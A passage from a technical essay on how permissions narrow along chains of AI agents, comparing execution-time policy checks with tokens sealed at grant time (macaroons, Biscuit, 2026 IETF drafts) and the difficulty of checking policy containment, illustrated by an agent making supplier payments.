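Lazy evaluation may also save less work for agents. The payment agent might make 200 payments under a single grant. Lazy evaluation would then consult three policies 200 times, whereas eager evaluation would combine them once and do 200 lookups. The main reason to evaluate agents' permissions lazily is therefore to apply current policies.

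Both methods drop a procedure's permissions from the calculation once it finishes and leaves the stack. In another of Fournet and Gordon's examples, trusted code asks an applet for a file name, the applet answers "secrets" and finishes, and the trusted code then displays the file. The check succeeds because only trusted code is still on the stack. A similar problem arises when an agent acts on a web page summary from a less trusted agent.

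Abadi and Fournet (2003), in *Access Control based on Execution History*, proposed basing current rights on all the code that has run. The system stores these rights in a variable and intersects them with the permissions of each piece of code that executes. After the applet has supplied a name, the right to read files is gone, and trusted code that still needs it has to restore it explicitly. Silverlock's restrictions on a run work similarly, except that nothing can restore a lost right before the run ends.

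Java eventually dropped stack inspection. *JEP 411* (Mullan, 2021), which proposed deprecating the Security Manager, the component that enforced these checks, reported that server software had rarely used it. The Security Manager was later disabled (Oracle, *The Security Manager Is Permanently Disabled*). One reason was that every caller needed every permission. If a library didn't use `doPrivileged`, administrators had to give its permissions to all the code that called it, and work out the list again after each update (Inside Java, *Security and Sandboxing Post SecurityManager*, 2021). *JEP 486* (Mullan and Buckley) counts more than 1,200 methods in Java's own libraries that had to raise their privileges, some for purposes as ordinary as reading the time-zone file. Most applications that turned the Security Manager on granted all permissions.

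Agent chains are shorter than call stacks, and each hop is usually a deliberate grant, so administrators should have fewer policies to keep consistent. But they still face the same pressure whenever the last agent needs a permission that nobody earlier in the chain has any reason to hold.

### When the chain record is missing or forged

An intersection of no sets excludes nothing, so a program that searches a list of policies for a refusal will allow any request when the list is empty, unless it handles that case separately. Early Java systems differed on a similar point. Wallach and Felten report that when the search reached the end of the stack without finding a refusal or a privileged caller, Netscape's browser refused the operation, while Sun's and Microsoft's software allowed it. For agents, Red Hat's engine refuses any request that has no user in its chain. This is safe, but it prevents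 agents in the demonstration from doing scheduled work of their own.

Records of the delegation chain are often lost when one agent hands work to another. Surapani and colleagues describe an orchestrator that gives a sub-agent a partial description of the task. The sub-agent then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software platform instead of the user. Java had the same problem with threads. Each new thread starts with an empty stack, so Java attaches a copy of the parent thread's security context when it creates the thread. An agent that queues a job for another agent needs to attach the delegation chain to the job in the same way.

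A partly missing chain is harder to notice. If the record were missing the planning agent and Dana's grant to it, the company's policy and the payment agent's grant would remain, and together they allow a $3,000 payment to S4. The decision point can detect the gap by checking that the recipient of each grant is the issuer of the next, as SPKI requires. Here the check would fail because Dana never made a grant to the payment agent.

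Wallach and Felten also considered forgery in a design for calls between computers. The calling computer sends its chain record, and the receiving computer treats the whole record as the sender's claim and always counts the sender's own authority in the decision. A dishonest sender gains nothing by inventing a chain, because the strongest claim it can make is that it authorises the access itself, and it can make that claim truthfully.

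This protects a service from callers with little authority of their own. It protects less well against a compromised agent with broad standing access, which could leave Dana out of the record so that the service checks the request against the agent's authority alone. For such agents, the platform should supply the chain, or the people and agents who made the grants should sign them.

### When a policy is unavailable or too generous

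Suppose the database containing Dana's grant does not respond. If either of the other policies denies the payment, the system can reject it without knowing what the grant contains. The system needs a rule for unavailable policies only when every policy it can reach allows the request.

Refusing in that case, known as failing closed, keeps the guarantee but makes the agent depend on every database in the chain. If three databases are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently, all three are available about 99.7% of the time. The agent would be stopped for roughly 26 hours a year, compared with 9 for a single database. Failing open, which means deciding without the missing policy, avoids these stoppages but lets an attacker who can knock a database offline choose which policy to remove from the intersection. A possible compromise is to use a saved copy of the policy, but it may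 include a grant that someone has since withdrawn.

For payments and other actions that are hard to reverse, failing closed is the better default. Silverlock requires the shared system that holds the ceilings and restrictions to fail closed. When a run reads protected data, the harness withholds the data until every enforcement point has confirmed the new restrictions.

A policy that is available but wrong is harder to notice when it allows too much, because everything appears to work, than when it refuses too much, because a payment fails and somebody complains. When only one policy is wrong, the intersection limits the damage, because the others still apply. An error in the component that combines the policies is worse. If someone wrote "or" for "and" in Red Hat's engine, every agent would gain access at once, and the agents contain no checks to catch it. The proof in *Overlaying Governance*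 likewise assumes that the rule for finding authorised people is no broader than the original permission. If an administrator makes it broader, the system will still answer promptly and consistently, but it will approve too many requests.

Adding enforcement points helps with only some of these errors. In Silverlock, both the harness and the network block forbidden connections, so one can still block a connection if the other has a bug. But both take their rules from the same place, so a mistake in the rules affects both. To find excessive permissions, the design compares each task template with the logs and proposes removing permissions that have gone unused across many successful runs. A policy owner approves or rejects each proposal, since an unused permission may exist for a rare emergency. Approved changes apply only to later runs.

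## How does a system seal the result at grant time?

Execution-time evaluation works only if the decision point can reach every policy in the chain. Dana's bank probably cannot query her company's policy database, and it is even less likely to reach the planning agent's records. Grant-time sealing puts what the bank needs into the token. An authorization server can issue a narrower token at each hop, holders can add restrictions to the token they received, or each holder can sign a new token for the next agent.

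### A new token from the server at each hop

In OAuth Token Exchange, the planning agent sends its token to the company's authorization server, which issues tokens, and asks for one that the payment agent can use. Jones and colleagues describe the same exchange between ordinary services, where a service receives a token with a request and exchanges it for one it can use to call a backend service. The authorization server decides what the new token allows and signs it, so the bank only has to trust that server.

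The nested `act` field in the new token can name the planning agent as an earlier actor, but only for information, and it doesn't show what that agent was allowed to do. The standard also doesn't require the agents to sign their own entries. If the server mistakenly gave the payment agent a $3,000 limit, the bank could see the planning agent's name in the token but not the $2,000 limit Dana had set for that agent.

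*Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding a record for each hop, which can include the policy that the delegating agent passed on. Before issuing a token, the server checks that the delegating agent's own token is valid, permits delegation and covers the requested authority. The server must sign the record. The proposal recommends, but doesn't require, that the delegating agent sign it too, so that a compromised server can't invent a delegation on its own. A service such as a bank loses that protection if it accepts records without the agent's signature. The wording also needs fixing, because one passage lets an agent pass on authority equal to its own, while another requires a strict subset.

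With a central server, the company can refuse the planning agent's overly broad request immediately and keep a list of every token in use, but each hop requires a network call. Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, objects that every delegation then depends on the server being available, which is awkward for agents that delegate in quick succession, across organisations or over a poor connection.

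### Restrictions that any holder can add

Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) introduced macaroons, tokens that a holder can narrow by adding restrictions, called caveats, without contacting anyone. The design relies on HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short tag from which nobody can feasibly work out the key.

Suppose the bank issues a macaroon for the company's payments and keeps the secret key *K* to itself. Each tag becomes the key for computing the next one.

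| Added by | Text | New tag |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Identifier *i* | *T*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *i*) |
| Bank, at the company's request | *c*₁: S1 to S5, up to $10,000 | *T*₁ = HMAC(*T*₀, *c*₁) |
| Dana | *c*₂: S1 to S3, up to $2,000, until 17:00 | *T*₂ = HMAC(*T*₁, *c*₂) |
| Planning agent | *c*₃: S2 and S4, up to $3,000, until 18:00 | *T*₃ = HMAC(*T*₂, *c*₃) |

The payment agent receives the identifier, all three caveats and *T*₃, but none of the earlier tags. When it requests a payment, the bank looks up *K*, recomputes the chain from the identifier and compares the result with *T*₃. If they match, the bank evaluates every caveat against the request. Fly.io's article *Macaroons Escalated Quickly* implements the cryptographic check in a loop of a few lines.

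The payment agent would need *T*₂ to delete *c*₃, but it never had *T*₂ and cannot derive it from *T*₃. It would need *T*₁ to loosen *c*₂. Adding a fourth caveat takes only *T*₃. Hacking Distributed (2014) gives the example of a startup that claims to want only a user's address book. If the site that holds the address book accepts macaroons, the user can add a caveat that limits the startup to the address book, even if the site never offered that option.

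The planning agent's caveat is too wide, but this does no harm because the bank requires every caveat to hold. A payment to S4 fails on *c*₂, as does a payment of $2,500. The bank therefore never has to compare caveats with each other. It applies the intersection rule to one request at a time, as an execution-time system does, but people and agents wrote the caveats when they made their grants. A caveat can still refer to current information, such as today's list of approved suppliers.

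Macaroons suit a service that checks its own tokens, because anyone else would need *K* to check them and could then use it to create new ones. Biscuit, a later token format, replaces the shared secret with public-key signatures, which anyone can verify but only the holder of a private key can make. According to the Biscuit library's documentation, each signature covers the contents of one block and the public key for the next. A holder with the matching private key can add a block, but later blocks can only restrict what the first one allows.

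A holder can also seal a Biscuit token so that nobody can add to it. If Dana did this to stop the planning agent from delegating, the agent could still hand over the sealed token but could not narrow it first.

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) presents the Agent Identity Protocol with working code. The protocol uses an ordinary signed token for a single hop and a Biscuit token for longer chains. In one example, the Biscuit token's first block allows every tool and a budget of $5. An orchestrator passes on searching and browsing with 50 cents, and a research agent passes on searching alone with 10 cents. Each delegation must stay within its parent's tools, budget and expiry time, and within a maximum depth set in the first block. It must also state its purpose, to help later auditing. The budgets are ceilings written into tokens, and the verifier doesn't add up what an agent has spent, so the software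 running the agents must do so.

In tests, AIP rejected all 600 attempted attacks, while ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six types. This evidence is weaker than the figures suggest, because the attempts were 100 repetitions of each attack, and one of the two types that ordinary tokens missed, a delegation with an empty purpose field, only breaks a rule that AIP itself introduces. The tests show that the software enforces its own rules. They don't test whether someone can use a copied token before it expires, and Prakash acknowledges elsewhere that the token alone doesn't prevent this.

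### Child tokens that must fit inside their parents

In Niyikiza's Attenuating Authorization Tokens, each token is a signed list of tools, with limits on the arguments an agent may supply to each, and is tied to its holder's key. An authorization server issues the first token, called the root. The root's holder can sign a child token for another agent without contacting the server, and that agent can sign a child token in turn.

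Suppose the company's server issues Dana's software a root token for S1 to S5, up to $10,000, until 20:00. Dana's software signs a child token for the planning agent with the usual limits, and the planning agent signs one for the payment agent. The draft sets six conditions, called invariants.

| Invariant | Requirement | Planning agent's grant |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation authority | The parent's holder signed the child | Pass |
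| Depth | The child is exactly one level deeper, and within the chain's maximum | Pass, if the maximum is at least 2 |
| Lifetime | The child expires no later than its parent | Fail: 18:00 is after 17:00 |
| Capability | The child adds no tools and loosens no limits | Fail: S4 and $3,000 |
| Linkage | The child contains a hash of its parent, a short code computed from the parent's contents | Pass |
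| Proof of possession | Whoever presents the chain controls the last holder's private key | Pass, if the payment agent signs |

In SPKI, a planning agent that leaves out the amount passes on Dana's limit unchanged. The capability invariant in Niyikiza instead requires a child token to name exactly the same arguments as its parent if the parent restricts any, so a token that leaves out the amount is invalid. The bank must also refuse a request that omits a restricted argument or contains one the token doesn't mention.

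The linkage invariant covers a case that the others miss. The planning agent might hold two grants from Dana with identical limits, one for March invoices and one for April. A child signed under the March grant would also pass the first four tests if checked against the April grant. Its payments would be within the limits, but a reviewer would connect them with the wrong task and approvals. Because the child contains a hash of the March token, it can't pass as a descendant of the April one.

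Limits on delegation depth can backfire in the same way as sealing a Biscuit. Niyikiza warns that if the maximum is too low, agents may reuse a broad token because they can no longer create a narrow one.

When the payment agent makes a request, it sends the whole chain. The bank checks the root's signature against a public key it already trusts. Then, for each parent and child in turn, it verifies the child's signature with the key named in the parent and tests the child's depth, lifetime, capabilities and link. Finally, it checks the request against the last token and verifies the proof of possession. The bank refuses the request if any of these checks fails.

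The bank checks the request only against the last token. This is enough as long as each token grants no more than its parent, so the bank has to catch any token that grants more. If the planning agent had set the expiry time to 17:00, its grant would have failed only the capability test. A bank that skipped that test would have found S4 and $3,000 in the payment agent's token and paid S4 up to that amount. A system that uses macaroons doesn't need this test, so it can't make this mistake.

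Since the chain includes every token, a bank could instead check the request against all of them, and a child token with wider limits than its parent would then do no harm. Comparing the tokens with each other, as the draft does, lets anyone who has the chain verify, before any agent makes a request, that authority narrows, but it requires a reliable way to tell whether one set of limits is narrower than another.

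To prove possession, the payment agent uses its private key to sign a short statement for each call. The statement identifies the token and contains a fresh serial number, the time, the tool and all the arguments. Including the arguments closes the gap in DPoP, which doesn't cover the body of a request, so a proof for paying S2 $1,500 can't be used to pay $15,000. However, a copied proof could still be used to pay the $1,500 a second time. The draft recommends accepting a proof for 30 seconds either side of the stated time, which leaves a copy usable for about a minute. For payments and other actions with side effects, the bank must therefore record the serial numbers it has already accepted, and if it has several enforcement points, they must share those records. The bank can verify the chain offline, but it needs these records to decide on payments safely.

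### The parent token still works

The day Niyikiza announced the draft on the OAuth mailing list, Neil Madden objected that it lacks a protection macaroons have. Adding a caveat to a macaroon replaces the old tag, so the next agent never receives the wider credential. Under the draft, the payment agent receives the root token and the planning agent's token as part of its chain, and both remain valid after the child token is signed. Madden asked what would stop an agent at the end of the chain from presenting one of those earlier tokens.

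Niki Niyikiza (2026) replied that parent tokens stay valid on purpose, because an orchestrator often hands narrow tokens to several agents while still using its own. A copied parent token is useless without its holder's private key. Niyikiza conceded that someone who steals the key can do everything the token allows until it expires or somebody revokes it, and that the design has no equivalent of the macaroon's replaced tag. Niyikiza promised to add this comparison to the draft's security section. The version dated 15 June, the day of the exchange, does not contain it.

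This answers Madden's specific question, provided the agents have separate keys. The difference from macaroons is smaller than it first appears, because a thief can also steal a macaroon that a planning agent keeps for later use. If software runs the planning agent and the payment agent in one process with one key, the payment agent could present the planning agent's token and spend within that token's wider limits. Niyikiza's draft recommends separate keys for agents that plan and agents that call tools, but the bank cannot check whether the same party holds both keys.

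*Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) concedes the same point about a similar design and relies on short lifetimes, keys and lists of revoked tokens. Its verification steps require a valid signature on every token but don't specify whose key must sign a child token. A verifier that followed those steps literally might accept a child token that a thief created from a copied parent token and signed with the thief's own key. Niyikiza's first invariant rules this out.

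### Rejecting the chain or clipping it

The planning agent's grant lists S2 and S4, but Dana let the agent pay only S1 to S3. A verifier can reject the whole grant or clip it to the part that Dana's grant covers.

| Design | Treatment of the grant | Pay S2 $1,500 at 16:00 | Pay S4 $1,500 at 16:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaroons and Biscuit | The bank applies every restriction | Allow | Refuse |
| SPKI | The bank merges the certificates | Allow | Refuse |
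| Niyikiza | The bank rejects the chain | Refuse | Refuse |
| Asor, when the issuer follows the rules | The issuer clips the token to S2, $2,000 and 17:00 | Allow | Refuse |

Neither treatment lets the payment agent pay S4, and only clipping lets it pay S2, which everyone in the chain approved. But clipping also hides an error, because the planning agent evidently treated payments to S4 as within its authority. The payment agent may pay half the invoices before its payment to S4 is refused, and someone then has to work out why the job stopped.

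The planning agent signs the token by itself, so unless its software checks the limits at that point, the mistake is found only when the bank rejects the chain. By then, the payment agent has the token and can't repair it. It is better for the planning agent's software to compare the two grants before signing and report that S4 is outside Dana's limits.

Asor combines clipping and rejection. The issuer clips the requested authority to its meet with the parent's authority, so the result can't exceed the parent's. The verifier still rejects any child token that is wider than its parent, because a compromised agent can skip the clipping and sign a token that grants any authority. This seems the best arrangement for child tokens, as long as the issuer also tells the requesting agent what it has removed.

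### The status of the 2026 drafts

The designs by Niyikiza, Asor, and Liu and colleagues are Internet-Drafts, which are proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that standardises internet protocols. A draft lapses after six months unless renewed. Two related drafts focus on recording who took part in a chain. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six ways of preserving the list of actors from one exchange to the next, which differ in how much of the list they disclose. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to use the `act` field across several kinds of token.

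| Draft | Dated | Expiry of that version | Main addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | March 2026 | 18 September 2026 | A record of each hop, signed by the server |
| McGuinness | April 2026 | 1 November 2026 | Consistent actor fields |
| Niyikiza | June 2026 | 17 December 2026 | Child tokens signed by holders |
| Prasad and colleagues | June 2026 | 17 December 2026 | Actor lists that survive each exchange |
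| Asor | September 2026 | 7 March 2027 | Clipped child tokens and revocation lists |

None of these is a standard, so their formats will probably change. Asor aims to converge with Niyikiza, and the two drafts already use the same names for their depth and linkage fields, but their rules for which tokens are valid still differ. If a parent token restricts only the supplier and its child adds a limit on the amount, the child is valid under Asor. Under Niyikiza, it is valid only if the parent listed the amount and marked it as unrestricted.

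### Does a signed bound protect against a misconfigured policy engine?

*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo et al., 2026) supports sealing, arguing that signed limits survive mistakes that would defeat a policy engine. Its design gives each agent an identity card that states the most it may ever do. The developer declares the permissions the agent could need, the company that runs it selects some of them, and a registry signs the card after checking that the selection is within the declared permissions. An agent can obtain a card for a child agent only if the child's permissions are within its own.

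When agent A asks agent B to do something, the system computes

*S*(session) = *S*(policy) ∩ *S*(A) ∩ *S*(B)

where *S*(A) and *S*(B) are the signed maximums and *S*(policy) is what B's current policy allows. InterSAGE therefore rejects over-wide grants when it issues cards and takes an intersection when agents interact.

If an administrator accidentally sets the policy to allow every tool, a system that relies on a single policy engine makes every tool available. In InterSAGE, the same mistake means *S*(policy) excludes nothing, but agents still can't exceed the permissions on their cards, because widening a card would require a forged signature. In Red Hat's engine, writing "or" instead of "and" would widen every agent's access at once. A signed limit would contain that error only if a component other than the faulty engine checked it.

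Zou and colleagues go further and claim that a misconfigured policy can never grant unauthorized capabilities. That holds only for capabilities outside the card, so a signed card protects well against a policy error only if its limits are already close to what the task needs. Suppose the payment agent's card covers S1 to S5 up to $10,000, since the agent serves several employees, and the policy is supposed to restrict it to S2 and $2,000 for this job. If someone deletes the restriction, the card still allows the agent to pay S5 $9,000. The paper's example permissions are broader still, such as reading files or fetching data from a network. A card written in those terms would show whether an agent can make payments, but it wouldn't contain Dana's $2,000 limit.

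The other objection is that a mistake made at issuance is sealed in too. If an administrator types $20,000 instead of $2,000 into the grant, the system signs $20,000, and every later check confirms that the figure is authentic. InterSAGE assumes that its registry is honest and correctly verifies who built and who runs each agent. Niyikiza lists over-broad root tokens among the threats that the draft doesn't address. InterSAGE has some protection because the developer and the operator set limits separately, so an operator's error can't grant more than the developer declared. But the developer doesn't know which suppliers Dana's company uses, so the developer's limit is bound to be loose.

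Zou and colleagues present an architecture without measurements and compare it with other systems only by design. Their argument supports using a signed limit as a second barrier around a live policy more strongly than it supports trusting the signed limit alone. If the company finds a mistaken $20,000 figure in a live policy, it can correct the figure before the next payment, but every token that already contains the figure keeps it until the token expires or someone revokes it.

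## Can a program tell whether one policy is narrower than another?

A bank that follows Niyikiza's draft has to check that each child token allows no more than its parent, a relation called policy containment. A parent policy *P* contains a child policy *C*, written *C* ⊆ *P*, if *P* allows every request that *C* allows. An execution-time check tests one request against each policy, whereas a containment check has to cover every possible request.

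One counterexample, a request that the child allows and the parent refuses, disproves containment. For the planning agent's grant, a $1 payment to S4 is a counterexample. Proving containment by trying requests takes far longer, because the program has to try all of them. With five suppliers, amounts in whole cents up to $10,000 and times to the minute, Dana's example already has 7.2 billion possible payments in a day. An argument such as a file name makes the number practically unlimited. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues report in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* that customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, quickly run into this problem when they try to list every request. A program has to work from the text of the two policies instead, and how hard that is depends on the policy language.

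### How the policy language affects the difficulty

| What policies may contain | Example | Deciding containment |
|---|---|---|
| Lists and ranges | S1 to S3, up to $2,000 | Easy |
| Conditions joined by "and", "or" and "not" | Approved supplier, and either a matched invoice or a manager's signature | coNP-complete |
| Regular expressions | Files that match `invoices/*/2026-??.pdf` | PSPACE-complete |
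| Datalog rules without restrictions | Anyone an approver appoints is also an approver | Undecidable |
| Program code | Any function that returns true or false | Undecidable |

For a list, the program looks up each of the child's suppliers on the parent's list. For a range, it compares the two ends.

Yes-or-no conditions are harder because they interact, and thirty of them have more than a billion combinations of answers. If the parent refuses everything, it contains the child only if no combination satisfies the child's conditions. Deciding that is a coNP-complete problem. In a coNP problem, a "no" always has a short proof, here one combination that satisfies the child's conditions, but a "yes" may not. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as any other in the class. No known method always solves it in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power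 of the policies' length, and finding one would prove that P = NP.

Comparing regular expressions, which describe patterns of text, is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and it includes all of coNP. Backes and colleagues put the comparison of AWS policies in this class because the policies use wildcards, `*` for any number of characters and `?` for exactly one. Shortcuts, such as checking only how a text starts and ends, easily go wrong. For example, "abc" starts with ab and ends with bc, but it doesn't match `ab*bc` because the pattern needs two separate b's.

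Datalog is a language of logical rules, which can refer to themselves. Given one request and a fixed set of facts, a program can always work out what the rules allow. But no program can decide, for every pair of Datalog policies, whether one permits only requests that the other also permits, whatever the facts are. Biscuit tokens use Datalog but avoid this problem, because the verifier checks one request against each restriction and never compares the restrictions with each other.

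Suppose policies are written as program code. The parent policy refuses everything, while the child policy runs some program and allows a payment if that program ever finishes. The child allows nothing that the parent refuses only if the program runs forever, and no general method can determine whether a program runs forever.

These results all concern the worst case, so a checker for a difficult language can still accept the pairs it can prove and refuse the rest. A checker is sound if it never accepts a child policy that is wider than its parent, which keeps authority from growing along the chain. It is complete if it never refuses a narrower child, and an incomplete checker blocks some legitimate grants. Niyikiza lets others register new kinds of limit only if the comparison always finishes, is sound and gives the same result in every implementation, but doesn't require it to be complete.

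### The rules for child tokens

Niyikiza's built-in limits mostly belong in the top row of the table. The draft compares them one argument at a time.

| Child's limit | Condition | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact value | The parent has the same value, or a list or range that includes it | $500 under "$0 to $2,000" | S2 under "anyone but S4" |
| Range | Both ends lie within the parent's range | $100 to $1,000 under "$0 to $2,000" | $100 or more under "$0 to $2,000" |
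| Allowed values | All are on the parent's list | S2 under "S1 to S3" | S2 and S4 under "S1 to S3" |
| Excluded values | They include all the parent's exclusions | Not S4 or S5 under "not S4" | Not S1 under "S1 to S3" |

If the parent accepts any value for an argument, the child may limit it in any way. The refusal in the bottom row is necessary, because "not S1" would also permit a payment to S9. The verifier also refuses the top row, even though paying S2 would avoid S4, because the draft lists which types of limit a verifier may compare and requires it to refuse every other pair.

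A similar gap affects amounts. Suppose the planning agent needs to allow only payments of exactly $500 or $750 under Dana's $2,000 limit. The draft doesn't accept a list of values as a narrower version of a range, so the verifier rejects the list. A range from $500 to $750 would pass, but it would also allow a payment of $600. The agent could instead sign two tokens, one for each amount. If its software isn't written to do that, a rule meant to keep authority narrow leads the agent to grant the broader range.

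The comparison is also easy to program backwards. The draft's general definition puts the parent first and the child second, but its pseudocode for conditions joined by "and" reverses the order. An implementer who confused the two would accept wider children and refuse narrower ones. Niyikiza describes this check as the novel part of the design and reports that its rules are still being formally verified.

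The ban on new argument names makes sense because the draft makes a limited argument compulsory and forbids any argument the token doesn't list. Suppose the parent token limits only the supplier and the amount, and the planning agent wants to add "dollars only". The new token would require a currency argument that the parent token forbids, so it would not be a narrower grant.

| Arguments in the request | Parent | Child |
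|---|---|---|
| Supplier, amount | Allow | Refuse, currency missing |
| Supplier, amount, currency | Refuse, currency not listed | Allow |

No request satisfies both tokens, so the parent doesn't contain the child. Dropping the amount would cause the same mismatch. The rule is strict because an unlisted argument might change what a payment does, for example by taking the money from a different account. If the parent lists no arguments, the child may add some. Otherwise, Dana's software has to list in advance, with "any value", every argument that a later agent may want to limit.

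### A narrower grant that the rules refuse

Suppose a parent allows payments of $0 to $50 or $50 to $100, perhaps because somebody combined two older rules. The child asks for $40 to $60. The parent allows every amount in that range, so there is no counterexample.

When limits are joined by "or", the draft requires each of the child's alternatives to fit inside a single one of the parent's alternatives. The child here has one alternative.

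| Parent's alternative | Part of $40 to $60 outside it |
|---|---|
| $0 to $50 | Above $50 |
| $50 to $100 | Below $50 |

Neither of the parent's alternatives contains the child's whole range, so the verifier refuses the chain. It would have accepted the same range if the child had written it as "$40 to $50 or $50 to $60". An execution-time system could handle either wording. For a $45 payment, it would find that both the parent's first alternative and the child's policy allow the payment.

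When the alternatives restrict only a single number, a checker could avoid the problem by joining ranges that touch before it compares them. This gets much harder when each alternative restricts several fields, because deciding whether many alternatives together cover another one is again coNP-complete. The draft's rule needs few comparisons, at most 200 for 10 simple alternatives in the child and 20 in the parent. Its wrong refusals seem acceptable for payments, since a wrong refusal delays a job but a wrong acceptance can lose money. The planning agent's software can also avoid such a refusal by splitting the range before it signs.

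### What Zelkova and Cedar's analyser can do

AWS's tool Zelkova compares two customer access policies by translating them into logical formulas. An SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, then looks for a request that the first policy allows and the second refuses. If the solver proves that no such request exists, the second policy allows every request that the first allows.

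Backes and colleagues give the example of two policies for a course folder. One lets students read an exam, and teaching assistants read the exam and its answers. The other lets everyone read everything in the folder, except that students may not read the answers. Zelkova shows that the second policy allows everything the first does. The first does not allow everything the second does, because the second also lets strangers read files such as the class roster. The second policy's author was presumably thinking only of students and assistants.

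Although the general problem is PSPACE-complete, Backes and colleagues found that Zelkova answered 99% of real policy questions in under 160 milliseconds. Torlak (2026) writes in *SymCert* that Zelkova is sound but not complete, and that AWS now runs it a billion times a day.

Those speeds come from policies that customers wrote to get work done. A compromised agent could deliberately write a child grant that is slow to compare, so a bank would need a time limit and would have to refuse the grant if the comparison exceeded it. Two banks with different limits could then disagree about the same token, which would violate Niyikiza's requirement of identical results.

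A conference talk from outside Amazon, *Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, argued that AWS policies probably don't need Zelkova's formal guarantees. That may be right for a team reviewing its own policies, where a missed case is an ordinary bug. It is less convincing for delegation, where an untrusted agent may write the child policy and can exploit any case the checker misses.

AWS designed a newer policy language, Cedar, so that a solver can analyse it soundly and completely. Torlak proved both properties for five analyses, including containment, in Lean, a programming language that checks mathematical proofs. On eight example applications with 2 to 15 policies each, the median query took under 20 milliseconds to generate and under 40 to solve. The tool found two likely mistakes in each of three applications, such as a policy that had no effect because another already allowed everything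 it allowed.

The proofs assume that the solver is correct and that the data is well formed, with no references to missing users or files. They cover the Lean version, but AWS's production service runs a Rust translation, which developers test every day against the Lean version on random inputs.

AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* lists four possible results from Cedar's comparison tool: equivalent, more permissive, less permissive and incomparable. The planning agent's grant would be incomparable with Dana's, because it adds S4 and leaves out S1. A check on child grants should accept only "equivalent" and "less permissive".

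A less permissive policy can still be wrong. In AWS's example, a photo-sharing policy lets owners see their own photos and lets everyone see image files that aren't private. A developer splits it into three simpler policies, one of which forbids access to private files. The tool reports that the new set is less permissive, because owners can no longer see their own private photos. The new set would still pass a check on delegated authority, because it allows nothing that the original policy didn't.

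Comparing policies in pairs also isn't enough when several of them combine. In *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*, Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues (2025) describe an identity named Ace in account 111 that requests a photo from storage in account 222. The storage policy gives access to account 111 as a whole, and a policy in account 111 gives access to Ace, so AWS allows the request. But a program that checks Ace's name against each policy separately and intersects the results refuses the request, because the storage policy doesn't mention Ace.

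Barnett and colleagues solve this by checking the storage policy against the account and the other policy against Ace. Dana's chain needs the same approach, because the company's policy names Dana, not the payment agent. When Barnett and colleagues tested their model against the real authorization engine, they found unusual cases that led AWS to correct its documentation.

### Scopes without a shared ordering

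Cedar's tool compares the two policies using a single schema, which describes the types of user, resource and action. If two companies each refer to "approved suppliers" but keep different lists, a comparison that treats them as the same list can give the wrong answer.

Scopes in ordinary language are harder still to compare, because they don't define a set of requests. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* gives the example "investigate the failed deployment", which may involve reading files, starting processes, using credentials and changing configurations. Whether it is narrower than "keep the website running" depends on which of those actions each phrase includes. Dana might tell one agent to "pay our usual suppliers", and that agent might tell another to "settle this month's invoices". A usual supplier may not have sent an invoice this month, and an invoice may come from a new supplier,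 so on the most natural reading neither instruction is narrower than the other.

*Overlaying Governance* argues that nobody can list in advance every action an agent might take, and that limiting which resources it can access is more practical. A program can compare a rule like "edit proposals but not budgets" with another policy, as long as somebody has labelled which documents are proposals and which are budgets.

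The ordering in a formal vocabulary comes from rules that somebody chose. In Asor's draft, `crm.*` covers `crm.read` and everything else below `crm`, but not `crmx.read`. The rule uses only the names, so if an administrator later adds `crm.delete`, every existing grant of `crm.*` covers it too. For limits that aren't numbers, the draft lets people declare a ranking, such as "none", "internal" and "any" for where data may go. Two companies can use that same ranking but mean different networks by "internal".

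Comparing names can go wrong even inside one company. For example, the file path `/data/reports/../payroll` begins with `/data/reports`, but the two dots mean "go up one level", so it leads to the payroll folder. Niyikiza's example of a path rule therefore resolves such steps before comparing paths. For tool names, the draft instead compares the exact characters, with no aliases. A child that lists `send_payment` fails under a parent that lists `pay_supplier`, even if both names refer to the same operation.

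That refusal is safe, but a match can be wrong. Suppose one company's payment tool counts cents and another's counts dollars, and a gateway between them translates the tool's name but not the amounts. Dana's $2,000 limit appears as 200,000 and the planning agent's $3,000 limit as 3,000. The comparison accepts the child because 3,000 is less than 200,000.

*Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) requires a check, using only the conveyed authority, that no step in a delegation between organisations exceeds the one before. It also rules out relying on a shared policy store. To meet both requirements, the organisations need at least a common vocabulary or an agreed translation. For evidence that a human has approved an action, Reece treats a missing, incomplete or ambiguous translation as a failed check. The same rule would suit scopes.

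A translation can also be cautious instead of exact. Suppose company A labels data internal, confidential or secret, company B labels it green, amber or red, and amber could mean either confidential or secret. If a child grant from B covers data up to amber, A should treat the limit as secret before comparing it with the parent grant. If the parent grant covers data up to amber, A should treat the limit as confidential. Using the broadest reading of the child and the narrowest reading of the parent can lead A to reject valid child grants, but it never lets a child grant exceed its parent's authority.

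Evaluating one request requires less translation than comparing two policies. To decide whether the payment agent may send S2 $1,500, each organisation only has to express that supplier and that amount in its own policy's terms, without ordering the whole vocabulary. For a grant in ordinary language, a person or a language model first has to turn the sentence into suppliers and amounts. A containment check can then keep the result within Dana's own authority, but it won't catch a translation that lists S1 where Dana meant S2.

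## What happens when permissions change after a grant?

Suppose Dana's grants take effect at 09:00, and at 14:00 the company cuts her limit from $10,000 per payment to $500. A decision point that reads current policies applies the new figure to the next request, so the payment agent's limit drops to $500, the lowest in its chain. A bank that relies on a token sealed at 09:00 and valid for eight hours keeps accepting payments of up to $2,000 until 17:00, so for three hours the agent can make payments that Dana can't make herself.

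### How long an old limit lasts

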